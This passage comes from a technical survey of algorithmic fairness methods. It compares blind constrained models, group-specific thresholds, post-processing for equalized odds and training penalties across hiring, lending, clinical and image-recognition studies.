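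Their simplest test used 2,000 simulated job candidates, with 70% for training and 30% for testing. Past hiring depended only on work experience, and the chance of being hired passed 50% at about 10 years. Men averaged 11 years and women 5. Women also had longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. (The printed formulas give the longer hair and the greater experience to the same group, but the text and the results make the intended design clear.)

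Lipton and colleagues then trained a linear model with the covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues, which requires both groups to have the same average distance from the decision boundary. The constraint nearly equalized the hiring rates, with women hired 1.05 times as often as men. Several women with more than 12 years of experience lost a job because their hair was short, and several long-haired men with too little experience got one.

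This happens because the constraint requires men and women to have the same average score. In the intended design, men average 6 more years of experience than women, and women's hair averages about 9.7 units longer. The average scores can match only if each unit of hair length counts for about 6/9.7, or 0.62, years of experience. A woman with 12 years of experience and a hair length of 5 then scores 12 + 3.1 = 15.1, and a man with 8 years and a hair length of 15 ranks above her with 8 + 9.3 = 17.3.

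A better training method would not remove the effect. Zhang, Li and colleagues derived the most accurate blind rule for demographic parity, which adjusts each person's score by the estimated probability that they belong to each group. A woman whose record resembles a typical man's therefore receives nearly the same adjustment as a man. Their post-processing version makes the same adjustment, so the problem comes from hiding the attribute at decision time, whether the developer imposes the constraint during training or on the model's outputs.

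If the other features fully determine a person's group, a flexible enough model can infer it and make the same decisions as a model that explicitly sets a separate threshold for each group. Lipton and colleagues considered such a model no less legally suspect than one that uses the attribute directly. They also warned that developers benefit from adding features that predict the group but not the outcome, because these features make the constraint easier to meet.

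### Group thresholds on the same data

Lipton and colleagues argued that openly setting a threshold for each group is better than using a blind rule when a decision-maker wants equal acceptance rates. Suppose both rules accept the same number of people from each group. The threshold rule accepts those with the highest probability of success in each group. If the blind rule accepts anyone else, it must pass over someone in the same group with a better chance, so it cannot be more accurate. The threshold rule also keeps the order of candidates within each group, and a developer can cap the disadvantaged group's threshold so that none of its members loses a place.

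They tested this on about 9,000 applicants to a master's program in computer science, half of them held back for testing. The real admission rates for men and women were within 1% of each other, so they created a bias by changing 25% of the admitted women's labels to rejections. An ordinary logistic regression then admitted women at 71.4% of the men's rate.

The blind model could raise this ratio to at most 77.6%. Group thresholds reached a similar 78.3% at the same accuracy, but they could also bring the ratio to about 100% with a further accuracy loss of less than 1%. The blind model had little information about gender, because the other features predicted it only slightly better than chance, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.59. Of the 43 applicants whom only the constrained model rejected, 5 were women.

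The results below come from the same comparison on five public datasets. The ratio is the disadvantaged group's rate of positive predictions divided by the other group's. The last column shows what thresholds achieved at the same accuracy as the blind model.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, blind model | Ratio, ordinary model | Ratio, blind model | Ratio, group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
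| Income | 0.85 | 0.85 | 31% | 29% | 52.9% |
| Bank marketing | 0.89 | 0.89 | 82% | 102% | 100.3% |
| Credit card default | 0.82 | 0.74 | 88% | 85% | 100.0% |
| Employee attrition | 0.87 | 0.86 | 65% | 69% | 100.4% |
| Customer attrition | 0.80 | 0.79 | 49% | 84% | 100.2% |

Thresholds came much closer to parity than the blind model on four datasets, and both methods reached parity on the marketing data. The blind model made the ratio slightly worse on the income and credit data. The covariance constraint may explain some of this, because it only roughly approximates acceptance rates, and Lipton and colleagues tested no other training method. Their theorem covers every blind model, but it assumes the developer knows the true probabilities.

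The theorem also concerns acceptance rates, and Lipton and colleagues acknowledged that their results do not directly apply to equal opportunity. The optimality result of Hardt and colleagues covers that case for accuracy. The argument about ranking is weaker under equalized odds, because group-specific rules usually have to randomize, so they too can reject a stronger candidate and accept a weaker one from the same group.

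### The case for staying blind

The legal reply is that an employer often cannot use group thresholds, so it has to compare the blind model with an unconstrained one. American law also treats the design of a test differently from changes to its results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a case about a promotion exam for firefighters, the Supreme Court restricted race-based changes after the test but accepted that an employer may consider fairness to all groups while designing one. Lipton and colleagues conceded that training under a constraint fits this idea of fair test design well.

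Open thresholds also raise an ethical objection. Applicants can see that the standard depends on their group, and many people regard that as discrimination in itself. Lipton and colleagues accepted that the objection has force in some settings, such as American higher education, where Asian students are over-represented and also face discrimination. They answered that thresholds at least make the policy visible. Officials can debate how far apart two cutoffs should be, but would find it hard to reason about the weight of a training penalty.

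Relevant features can be proxies as well, so the problem would remain even if no employer gave a hiring model data on hair length. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), which Lipton co-wrote, describes an admissions model that reaches parity by favoring applicants in human-computer interaction, a field that more women have chosen, over applicants in machine learning. This leaves a woman who applies in machine learning worse off, and people benefit from staying in fields where their group is already common. Removing enough features to prevent this would also remove information about merit.

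The proxy results do not show that a blind constrained model is worse than an unconstrained one. Most of the admissions applicants who lost their places were men, as intended. But a developer who chooses a blind model for legal reasons should list the members of the disadvantaged group who were accepted without the constraint but rejected with it, and check which features caused the change.

### Fitting a correction with wrong group labels

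Sometimes the law permits group thresholds but the records of group membership are poor. An employer might have to guess the sex of past applicants from old files, while new applicants state theirs. Awasthi and colleagues studied this situation for equalized odds and found that, under the two conditions given earlier, a correction fitted on wrong group labels never widens the gap.

Labelling errors weaken the correction because they mix the groups, which makes the model look fairer than it is. Take groups A and B from the earlier example, with false and true positive rates of (0.2, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.6), and suppose that 20% of the labels in each group are wrong. The recorded true positive rates are then 0.76 and 0.64. The fitted rule lowers group A's recorded rate to 0.64 by accepting about 83% of its predicted positives and 4% of its predicted negatives. Applied to people's true groups, the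 rule gives these results:

| | Gap in true positive rates | Group A's error |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 20 points | 20% |
| Correction fitted on labels that are 20% wrong | 7 points | 26% |
| Correction fitted on true labels | 0 points | 30% |

If half the labels were wrong at random, the groups would look identical and the rule would not change the model. Awasthi and colleagues proved that, in a balanced case like this one, wrong labels never make the corrected rule less accurate than true labels would. In other cases the error was occasionally higher, usually by a negligible amount.

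They also tested guessed labels on 1,885 survey records about drug use. One model predicted whether a person had used a drug in the past decade, and another guessed the person's gender from two personality scores and was wrong 40% of the time. For amphetamines, the correction fitted on these guesses reduced the gap between men and women from 8.5 to 7.6 points among users and from 10.6 to 6.5 points among non-users. It raised the overall error from 31.7% to 33.9%, while a correction fitted on the true genders raised it to 35.2%. For cannabis, the gap among non-users grew from 5.2 to 7.3 points. The correction fitted on the true genders also widened that gap, so small samples are the likely cause.

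Awasthi and colleagues showed that even a moderate link between errors in the group labels and the model's predictions can make the correction widen the gap between groups. When they mislabelled only people whom the model had misclassified, the gap on a census income dataset grew sharply, even at moderate error rates. They suggested that guessing race from surnames could be safe if the model predicts creditworthiness from income, but this is doubtful if surnames also distinguish richer from poorer families within the same racial group. A developer can check for such a link on a small sample with verified groups by comparing how often the group labels are wrong for accepted and rejected people with the same true group and outcome.

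The guarantee requires true group labels at decision time, so it does not help a lender who is not allowed to ask applicants for their group or who would have to guess it for each new applicant. Awasthi and colleagues left to future work both errors in group labels at decision time and corrections for equal opportunity alone.

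## Measuring the accuracy cost and comparing methods

Imposing a constraint can lower accuracy in two ways. The constraint may rule out the most accurate decisions, in which case every method that satisfies it loses accuracy. The chosen method may also fall short of the most accurate rule the constraint allows. Switching methods can remove only the second loss, so a fair comparison has to measure the two separately.

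### Where the unavoidable cost comes from

Menon and Williamson (2018), in *The Cost of Fairness in Binary Classification*, showed that the unavoidable loss of accuracy depends on how much the features that predict the outcome also predict the group. A lender can use every feature that predicts repayment and still accept two groups at the same rate if those features contain no information about an applicant's group. If they also predict the group, the lender has to give up some information about repayment to make the acceptance rates equal.

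Suppose a lender knows only whether an applicant has a steady job. Half of all applicants have one, and 80% of them would repay, compared with 20% of the others, whatever their group. Accepting everyone with a steady job gives an error rate of 20%. The two groups are the same size, and the lender must keep their acceptance rates within 10 percentage points of each other. The cost grows as steady jobs become more concentrated in Group 1:

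| Group 1's share of steady jobs | Gap before the constraint | Lowest error without the group attribute | Lowest error with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 points | 20% | 20% |
| 55% | 10 points | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 20 points | 35% | 23% |
| 75% | 50 points | 44% | 32% |
| 90% | 80 points | 46% | 41% |

Without the group attribute, the lender can narrow the gap only by treating people with and without steady jobs more alike, which means making some decisions at random. If the lender can use the attribute, it can change decisions in one group without changing those in the other. Most real models have many more features and can use those that predict repayment but not the group, so they usually lose much less accuracy than the model in this example.

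The loss in accuracy also depends on how uncertain the changed decisions were. Rejecting an applicant with a 55% chance of repaying, instead of accepting them, adds 0.10 expected errors, while rejecting one with a 95% chance adds 0.90. A constraint therefore reduces accuracy only slightly when many applicants are close to the threshold.

### Estimates from a criminal court

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*, estimated what three constraints would cost in public safety. They used records from Broward County, Florida, the source of the data in the COMPAS dispute. Each rule detained 30% of defendants before trial, and the aim was to prevent as much violent crime as possible. The table compares the best rule under each constraint with the best rule under none:

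| What the rule equalizes between races | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees who are low-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Detention rates (demographic parity) | 9% | 17% |
| False positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

"Low-risk" here means defendants whom the unconstrained rule would have released. Demographic parity caused the largest losses, as it did in the credit study. The estimates come from one county and count only recorded offences, so any bias in policing affects them. They also take the risk scores as given. A different way of imposing the same constraint could reduce these losses only if it came with better scores.

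### Two errors in earlier comparisons

Hundreds of papers have claimed to improve on the 2016 post-processing method. Cruz and Hardt argued that two common errors make such claims hard to trust.

One error is to compare methods that violate the constraint by different amounts. Researchers usually apply post-processing so that the error rates match exactly, while most in-processing methods leave a small gap. Allowing even a small gap can raise accuracy a lot, as the earlier example of groups A and B showed. An in-processed model with a five-point gap can therefore look better than an exactly corrected one even if its scores are no better. Researchers can avoid this error by allowing post-processing the same gap, using the linear program described earlier.

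The other error is to compare methods that start from different base models. Boosted trees trained under a constraint may outperform a post-processed logistic regression just because the trees predict better. Using the same type of model for both does not fully solve this, because training under a constraint can itself make the model's scores better or worse.

Cruz and Hardt's solution is unprocessing, which removes the constraint from a finished model. The developer keeps the model's scores and picks the threshold for each group that gives the highest accuracy, with no limit on the gap. If π_r(f) is the result of post-processing a model f with permitted gap r, then unprocessing f gives π_∞(f).

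Suppose training under a constraint lowered every score in Group 1 by 0.15 and raised every score in Group 2 by 0.15, without changing the order of people within either group. A single threshold of 0.5 would then give more equal results. Unprocessing would set thresholds of 0.35 for Group 1 and 0.65 for Group 2, which would restore every original decision. If training had instead scrambled the order within the groups, no choice of thresholds could recover the lost accuracy. Unprocessing therefore separates a change in the effective decision thresholds from a change in the model's predictive ability.

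An ordinary model hardly changes when a developer unprocesses it. Cruz and Hardt proved that if a score is calibrated in every group, the best threshold for every group is c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN), where c_FP and c_FN are the costs of a false positive and a false negative. With the lender's cost ratio of 82 to 18, this threshold is the break-even point of 82%.

Unprocessing also lets us predict how post-processing will compare with constrained training. Suppose model A is 80% accurate with a 30-point gap, and model B, trained under a constraint, is 78% accurate with a 5-point gap. If unprocessing B raises its accuracy only to 79%, A has the better scores, and post-processing A to a 5-point gap should leave it at least as accurate as B. The counterexamples of Woodworth and colleagues show that this prediction can fail, so Cruz and Hardt tested how often it fails on real data.

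### The study of 11,000 models

The study compared 20 combinations of a learning algorithm and a fairness method:

| Approach | Methods | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | Boosted trees, random forest, neural network, logistic regression | 4 |
| Pre-processing | Learned fair representations and correlation remover, each with all four algorithms | 8 |
| In-processing | The reductions method (four algorithms), its grid search version (three) and FairGBM (boosted trees only) | 8 |

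Five of the six datasets came from the American Community Survey, a census survey, and had between 0.6 and 2.3 million records each. The tasks were to predict income, commuting time, health insurance coverage, change of address and employment. Cruz and Hardt ran each task once with the four largest racial groups and once with the two largest. The sixth dataset was a medical survey of 49,075 people in three racial groups, which made 11 evaluation settings in total.

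In each setting they trained 50 models per combination, each with randomly chosen settings such as the learning rate, for a total of 1,000. They then followed the same procedure:

1. Unprocess all 1,000 models on validation data.
2. Pick the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy, ignoring fairness.
3. Post-process that model's scores for equalized odds at every permitted gap, in steps of one percentage point, from zero up to the gap it has without a constraint.
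4. Compare the results on test data with all 1,000 original models.

In every setting, post-processing this single model matched or beat all the other methods at every level of constraint violation, within 95% confidence intervals. None of the in-processing methods found a better trade-off, even with up to 50 differently tuned models each. The reductions method and FairGBM were the best of the other methods. Learned fair representations could make the gap very small but lost a lot of accuracy.

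With four racial groups, the best scores in three of the five tasks came from a pipeline designed for fairness. Boosted trees trained on data altered by the correlation remover scored best for commuting time and employment, and boosted trees trained with the grid search version of the reductions method scored best for change of address. (One appendix caption lists grid search as the method for employment too.) Ordinary boosted trees scored best for income and health coverage.

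This qualifies Cruz and Hardt's advice to take the best unconstrained model available and adjust its thresholds. Their evidence favors post-processing for imposing the constraint, but a developer who trains only unconstrained models may miss the best scores. Cruz and Hardt suggest that fairness methods may have benefited from more computation. The next section covers other reasons a constraint can improve accuracy.

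The reductions method and its grid search took 10 to 100 times as long to run as ordinary boosted trees, and Cruz and Hardt gave these jobs 64 gigabytes of memory instead of 16. FairGBM added relatively little time. Solving the linear program for post-processing usually took a few seconds, and most of the remaining time went into computing scores for the data used to fit the thresholds. Half of all jobs finished within about 10 minutes, but the slow methods raised the average to 112 minutes.

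Post-processing also gave better control over the gap, which varied widely among the models trained under a constraint.

### How far the result extends

Cruz and Hardt tested only tabular data, not images or text. Boosted trees probably come close to the true probabilities on large tables, the condition under which Hardt and colleagues proved post-processing optimal. The medical survey, with far fewer records, gave the same overall result but with wide confidence intervals. Cruz and Hardt note that scores from small datasets may be further from the true probabilities, and call for more work on when post-processing stops being optimal in practice.

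The study covers equalized odds and tested only five of the hundreds of fairness methods in the literature. Few of the others have ready-to-use code. The best-performing rules also require knowing each person's group at decision time, which the law may forbid.

### Papers that report an advantage for in-processing

Liu and colleagues compared their training penalty with post-processing on a census income dataset, with gender as the group attribute. They averaged the results over 10 runs:

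| Method | Accuracy | Gap in true positive rates | Gap in acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 85.63% | 8.43 points | 16.52 points |
| Their penalty | 83.31% | 2.27 points | 2.42 points |
| Post-processing for equal opportunity | 80.25% | 2.12 points | 5.75 points |

The paper concludes that post-processing sacrifices too much accuracy. The two methods reached nearly the same gap in true positive rates, so this comparison largely avoids the first error. It does not clearly avoid the second, because the paper does not identify the base model for the post-processing run and does not unprocess the penalized network. The area under the ROC curve was 90.82% for the ordinary network and 84.35% for the post-processed model. Moving thresholds does not change the underlying scores, so either the base model was different or the 84.35% figure describes the adjusted outputs.

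A simple calculation suggests that post-processing could have done much better than the penalty. A developer could take the ordinary network and randomly reject some of the accepted people in the group with the higher true positive rate, until the gap in true positive rates fell from 8.43 to 2.27 points. This would create new errors for at most 6.16% of the positive cases, or about 1.5% of all people, since about 25% of the people in this dataset have a positive outcome. It would also remove some false positives. Accuracy would be at least 84%, which is higher than with the penalty.

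The calculation assumes that the published gaps describe yes-or-no decisions, not average scores. In this calculation, post-processing leaves a larger gap in acceptance rates than the penalty does, so Liu and colleagues' method may be a good choice for someone who wants both gaps to be small. But their experiment does not show that the method beats post-processing on equal opportunity.

Zhang and colleagues report large advantages for the in-processing version of their method for several categories, but over other in-processing methods. They evaluated post-processing separately. An appendix allows a direct comparison of their own two versions, with demographic parity as the constraint and a permitted gap of 0.1 percentage points:

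| Dataset | In-processing: accuracy | In-processing: gap | Post-processing: accuracy | Post-processing: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, two categories | 82.82% | 0.46 points | 83.16% | 0.54 points |
| Brazilian exam scores, five categories | 29.58% | 1.87 points | 27.52% | 0.57 points |
| Census income, five categories | 46.99% | 2.59 points | 44.31% | 5.53 points |
| Celebrity photographs, four categories | 71.51% | 1.60 points | 73.83% | 1.71 points |

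Every model exceeded the permitted gap on test data, and by different amounts, so the accuracies are not directly comparable. In-processing was more accurate and had a smaller gap on census income. It was also more accurate on the exam scores, but its gap was more than three times as large. Post-processing was more accurate on the other two datasets, but its gaps were slightly larger.

The census result is the best evidence for in-processing in either paper. Both versions used the same type of neural network, but without unprocessing it is unclear whether the constrained network had better scores or just a better way of meeting the constraint. The result is also compatible with Cruz and Hardt's, because neither version in Zhang and colleagues' paper uses the group attribute at decision time. The post-processing version therefore has to estimate each person's group, and errors in that estimate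 weaken the correction.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a model under the constraint until the gap fell to a chosen level and then post-processed it. On the exam and census data, this combination usually performed between the two methods used alone. Woodworth and colleagues' proposed combination has a theoretical guarantee, but these experiments give little reason to expect a practical gain from combining the methods.

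Both versions performed worse as the number of groups and categories grew. With 8 groups, 16 categories of photographs and a permitted equalized odds gap of 5 points, the gap on test data was 35 points for in-processing and 26 for post-processing, compared with 71 for an ordinary network. Accuracy fell from 56% to 49% with in-processing and 46% with post-processing.

### Models trained on private synthetic data

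Organizations that cannot share personal records sometimes release synthetic data, which consists of artificial records with similar statistics. They can also offer differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one person's record can affect what they release. They do this by adding noise, which can distort the patterns that a fairness method relies on.

Angelozzi and Arcolezi tested eight fairness methods on such data. They used four datasets, three learning algorithms and 12 levels of privacy, and repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds. Post-processing gave the most reliable results. The two best methods were the 2016 correction for equalized odds and reject option classification, which changes decisions close to the threshold in favor of the disadvantaged group. The reductions method kept accuracy close to that of an unadjusted model but removed less of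 the disparity.

To compare the approaches, Angelozzi and Arcolezi combined accuracy and fairness into a single distance from a perfect result:

S = √(0.5 × (1 − U)² + 0.5 × m²)

Here U is accuracy or the F1 score, another measure of prediction quality, and m is the gap between groups in true positive rates or acceptance rates. Lower values are better. The best post-processing method beat the best in-processing method in 79.2% of 11,088 paired comparisons, and beat the best pre-processing method in 72.8%.

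This score does not compare accuracy at equal gaps. A model with 80% accuracy and a 20-point gap gets 0.20, while one with 76% accuracy and a 5-point gap gets a better (lower) score of 0.17. A user who cares more about accuracy could reasonably prefer the first model. The study also did not unprocess the in-processed models, so it cannot show whether the scores those models output were worse.

Two other explanations for the post-processing methods' better performance seem less likely. These methods had the advantage of using real records to fit their corrections, but they still performed better when Angelozzi and Arcolezi replaced those records with private ones. Tuning the in-processing methods more carefully did not change the overall conclusion either.

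The choice of fairness measure mattered more. Averaged over all the methods and settings, fairness interventions reduced the gap between groups in true positive rates by 12 percentage points and in acceptance rates by 9, but increased the gap in overall accuracy by 2.

### When the labels are biased

All these comparisons measure accuracy against recorded outcomes. If the records are biased, a fairer model can appear less accurate because it does not reproduce the bias.

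Suppose two groups of 100 students take a course, and 60 in each group pass. Teachers correctly predict the result for everyone except 20 students in Group 2, whom they wrongly expect to fail. A model that learns to copy the teachers is 100% accurate on their predictions and 90% accurate on the real results, with a 20-point gap in predicted pass rates. A model that predicts the real results perfectly has no gap, but is only 90% accurate on the teachers' predictions. Someone who tests both models on the teachers' predictions would report that fairness lowers accuracy by 10 points, when it actually raises accuracy on the real results by 10 points.

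Defrance and colleagues included data of this kind in their ABCFair benchmark. The dataset describes 856 students and has two sets of labels: people's guesses at each student's school results, and the actual results. The benchmark trains each method on the guesses, then measures its accuracy and fairness against both sets. The actual results may still contain some bias, and such datasets are rare and usually small, so Defrance and colleagues also use the five large census tasks.

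Their benchmark addresses other differences that make published results hard to compare. Some methods handle only two groups, which can hide a disadvantage within a broad category. For example, results for women and for black people can each look acceptable while black women do badly. A method may also equalize decisions but not scores. If everyone in one group scores 0.55 and everyone in the other scores 0.95, a threshold of 0.5 accepts them all, but a loan officer who sees the scores may still treat the groups differently. Setting a separate threshold for each group does not help, because it leaves the scores unchanged.

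### Checklist for a comparison

A developer can use these checks to run a comparison or to judge a published one:

1. Choose the constraint first, and compare only methods that aim at it. In Liu and colleagues' income experiment, a penalty for demographic parity increased the gap in true positive rates from 8 to 20 points.
2. Give every method the same information at decision time. A rule that uses the group attribute has an advantage over one that does not.
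3. Use the same learning algorithms and a similar tuning effort for all methods, and report the computing time.
4. Unprocess every constrained model that produces scores. If one of them has the highest unprocessed accuracy, post-process its scores as well.
5. Compare accuracy at the same violation on test data, not at the same permitted gap. Plot the whole trade-off curve with confidence intervals, since a single point can favor either side.
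6. Include a trivial baseline. Fairea, an earlier benchmark that Defrance and colleagues describe, changes a model's decisions at random until it meets the constraint. A method that does no better is not worth using.
7. Check that the data leave something to correct. With two racial groups, Cruz and Hardt's most accurate models for employment and change of address had gaps below one percentage point before any correction.
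8. Be careful with popular small datasets. Cruz and Hardt avoided COMPAS because of measurement errors and features that leak the outcome. They also avoided the German Credit data, which has 1,000 records from 1973 to 1975 and does not reliably identify a person's sex.
9. Find out how the labels came about. If they record human judgments, test at least a sample against real outcomes before concluding that a constraint reduces accuracy.

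## Checking what a training constraint has done to the model

A constraint imposed in training may only shift a model's effective thresholds, which unprocessing can reverse, or it may make the model's predictions worse, which no choice of thresholds can repair. Researchers have documented worse predictions in constrained hospital and image models. They have also found cases where a constraint makes a model more accurate, mainly when the training data misrepresent one of the groups.

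### The argument for leaving the estimate alone

*Algorithmic Fairness* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) argued that a preference for fairness should not change how a developer estimates an outcome, but may change how someone uses the estimate, for instance by setting different thresholds for different groups.

Suppose a college has decided how many places to give to black and to white applicants. Within each group, it does best by admitting the students with the highest predicted grades. If it later wants more black students, it changes the number of places but still needs the same two rankings. A training constraint cannot improve rankings that are already as good as the data allow, and it may make them worse.

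The evidence comes from a simulation of college admissions, which *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) describes in more detail. The data come from a national survey of students who entered eighth grade in 1988, and cover 4,274 white and 469 black students who later attended a four-year college. The models predicted college grades from high-school records. The table shows the share of black students in the admitted class when 14% of the class has a grade point average below 2.75:

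| Model | Black share of admitted students |
|---|---|
| Does not use race | 7% |
| Uses data altered so that high-school predictors have the same average in both groups | 11% |
| Uses race | 19% |

The model that used race did better because test scores and other predictors related to college grades differently for black and white students. The race-blind model assigned a high risk of low grades to some students who belonged in the lowest-risk tenth. The paper gives a simpler example, in which managers give salesmen informative ratings but give every saleswoman the lowest rating. A model that doesn't use sex as an input will underestimate the women, while one that does will learn to ignore their ratings.

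This simulation is stronger evidence for letting the model use the group attribute than against training constraints, because none of the three models was trained with a constraint, and the altered data are only the closest equivalent. The data also include few black students. American colleges could not use the best-performing model today, because the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023.

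In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) formalize the argument in an economic model. When a policymaker who cares about equity builds the algorithm, that preference does not change the training procedure. Rambachan and colleagues conclude that this holds even when the data are biased, as long as they contain some signal.

The argument depends on several assumptions:

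- The law lets the decision-maker use the group attribute, both in the model and in setting thresholds.
- The model is flexible enough, and has enough data, to learn the true probabilities. The counterexamples of Woodworth and colleagues show what can happen when it is not.
- The decision-maker knows how the recorded outcome relates to the real one. Biased records can still rank people well within a group, but someone has to know about the bias to choose sensible thresholds.
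- The fairness goal concerns how many people in each group get a favourable decision, or how many errors each group suffers. A goal about the score itself, such as equal average scores, cannot leave the score alone.

### Lost accuracy and calibration in hospital models

*An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah, 2020) is the largest test of training penalties in medicine. It used three databases, with about 199,000 patients from Stanford's hospitals, 8.1 million from insurance claims and 26,000 from intensive care. The models predicted outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay or readmission within 30 days. The study tested 25 combinations of database, outcome and group attribute (race and ethnicity, sex, or age).

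In each setting, the researchers trained neural networks with six penalties, each at ten strengths. Each penalty targeted demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds, and compared groups by either their average scores or their whole score distributions.

Penalties for equal opportunity and equalized odds made predictions worse for every group, with few exceptions, and stronger penalties did more harm. One measure of prediction quality was the area under the ROC curve within each group. This area depends only on how the model ranks people in the group, so if it falls, new thresholds cannot fully restore the model's performance.

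These penalties require more than equal error rates at one threshold. If the scores of patients who go on to have the outcome have the same distribution in every group, and so do the scores of patients who don't, then all groups have the same ROC curve. Without a penalty, the area under the curve for predicting readmission was 0.78 for Asian patients and 0.66 for black patients. Unless training can improve predictions for black patients, the curves can match only if predictions for Asian patients get worse.

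The penalties also affected calibration, which was good in the ordinary models. Some loss is unavoidable when base rates differ. In the Stanford data, 0.6% of patients aged 30 to 44 died in hospital, compared with 4.0% of those aged 75 to 89. A model that gave both groups the overall average risk of 2.1% would overstate the younger patients' risk by a factor of 3.5 and understate the older patients' risk by about half. Equalized odds penalties on scores also conflict with calibration, as the impossibility theorem at the start of this report shows.

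The equal opportunity and equalized odds penalties generally worsened calibration within groups. Demographic parity penalties often changed it little, but sometimes worsened it as much. The models that predicted death, with groups defined by age, ended up with some of the largest differences in calibration between groups, and the change was mainly in a few age groups. If the ranking within each group is intact, a developer can restore calibration by recalibrating each group separately.

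There were exceptions. A demographic parity penalty raised the area under the curve for black patients from 0.66 to 0.69 in the readmission model. An equal opportunity penalty meant to reduce differences between men and women slightly increased the violation it targeted, from 0.0056 to 0.0069 on the paper's distance measure.

Pfohl and colleagues warn that fixed penalties may exaggerate the losses compared with a Lagrangian method, which stops penalizing the model once it meets the limit. They also kept the network settings that worked best without a penalty, which may have disadvantaged the penalized models.

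A developer can damage a model's calibration just by withholding the group attribute, even without adding a penalty term to training. *Designing equitable algorithms* (2023) describes a diabetes model that does not use race. Of the Asian patients to whom it assigns a 1.15% risk, close to 2% have diabetes, so the model recommends against screening people who would probably benefit from it.

### Levelling down in image models

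The gap between groups can shrink even when results get worse for all of them. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested existing fairness methods on networks that recognized features such as glasses or blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Gender was the group attribute. The table gives averages over 13 features for five of the methods, each compared with its own unconstrained baseline. Gaps are in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

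| Method | Accuracy, worse group | True positive rate, better group | True positive rate, worse group | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the gap | 90.1 → 87.9 | 73.9 → 56.1 | 61.3 → 52.3 | 12.5 → 3.8 |
| FairMixup, a penalty that uses blends of examples from both groups | 91.4 → 86.4 | 80.9 → 47.9 | 72.9 → 44.3 | 8.0 → 3.6 |
| Added synthetic images | 90.1 → 89.9 | 73.9 → 70.4 | 61.3 → 61.3 | 12.5 → 9.1 |
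| Reweighted examples | 89.5 → 89.1 | 72.3 → 67.4 | 57.1 → 59.7 | 15.2 → 7.7 |
| Separate final classifier for each group | 89.5 → 88.9 | 72.3 → 75.6 | 57.1 → 66.1 | 15.2 → 9.6 |

FairMixup missed far more positive cases in both groups. The penalty on the gap also increased the difference in accuracy between the groups from 4.3 to 6.6 points, while the gap in true positive rates shrank. Neither problem is visible in the last column, where FairMixup appears to have worked well.

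The paper's summary slightly overstates the damage by describing it as affecting all groups. Every existing method lowered the worse group's accuracy, but reweighting and separate classifiers raised its true positive rate.

Zietlow and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting each group's error into three parts: noise in the labels (N), error from a model too simple to fit the data (B, for bias) and error from depending too closely on a particular training sample (V, for variance). The expected gap between groups 1 and 2 is then

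|N₁ + B₁ + V₁ − (N₂ + B₂ + V₂)|

With simple models, N and B are the largest terms. Both show up in the training data, so a constraint applied to that data can reduce the gap. Large image networks can memorize their training data, so N and B are close to zero. The gap on new images is then roughly |V₁ − V₂|, which can't be measured on the training data.

The penalties still shrank the gap because a worse classifier can also satisfy the constraint. A coin toss, for example, has the same true positive rate in both groups. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that some penalties mainly add noise to training, which makes the network's predictions more like coin tosses. Demographic parity is an exception, as it is in the explanation by Veldanda and colleagues.

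### The objection to levelling down

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) traces the problem to the constraints. Equal opportunity requires two true positive rates to match, but it is met whether they match at 60% or at 90%. Developers usually choose the most accurate model that passes, and lowering the better group's rate is often the way to pass with the least loss of accuracy. The lender's best equal opportunity rule lowered the better group's rate for this reason.

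The paper calls this "strict egalitarianism by default", because the developer ends up valuing equality for its own sake without having decided to. A hospital that equalizes missed diagnoses by missing more of them in one group has helped no one. The objection is weaker when places are scarce, because a place one person loses goes to someone else.

The paper names two broad cases in which levelling down does not occur. In one, the search for the most accurate model fails. In the other, the model is too inflexible to treat the groups differently, so it cannot lower one group's results separately.

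Post-processing can also level down, as it did for the lender, but it keeps the original score, so anyone can see what each group lost and reverse the change. Damage from a training constraint is harder to see because the better model may never have been trained.

### Features that no longer reveal the group

Developers sometimes remove group information from a network's features, for instance with an adversary, so that others can build classifiers on those features. Such classifiers satisfy demographic parity, as explained earlier, which limits how accurate they can be. If a group's acceptance rate is a and its base rate is p, its error rate is at least |a − p|, because the share of the group accepted differs from the share that is actually positive by that amount.

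The lender's two groups repay at rates of 80% and 60%. If the lender accepts the same share of each group, the groups' error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points, whatever that share is. Their average error rate is therefore at least 10%, even if the original data predicted repayment perfectly.

Every rule that satisfies demographic parity has the same lower bound on its error, including a post-processed one. But a later user may be able to recover the lost accuracy, depending on what information the features keep. Suppose they keep each applicant's rank within their own group, from most to least likely to repay. The ranks do not reveal the group, but a user who knows it can recover all the lost accuracy by accepting the top 80% of one group and the top 60% of the other. If training scrambled the ranks, that information is lost, even to users who wanted equal opportunity or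 no constraint at all.

The adversarial face recognition network and the learned fair representations described earlier both lost accuracy, which suggests that this kind of damage is common.

### A constraint that corrects biased labels

All the losses so far are based on the assumption that the recorded outcomes are right. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) proved that when the recorded outcomes are wrong for one group, a constraint can lead to the most accurate classifier.

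Suppose an employer has records of 4,000 applicants, 3,000 from Group 1 and 1,000 from Group 2. Half of each group has a strong application. In both groups, 80% of strong applicants are qualified for the job and 20% of weak ones are. The best rule is to accept strong applicants from either group. But past evaluators wrongly marked half of the qualified people in Group 2 as unqualified, whether their applications were strong or weak:

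| Applicants | Group 1 | Group 2, truth | Group 2, as recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, qualified | 1,200 | 400 | 200 |
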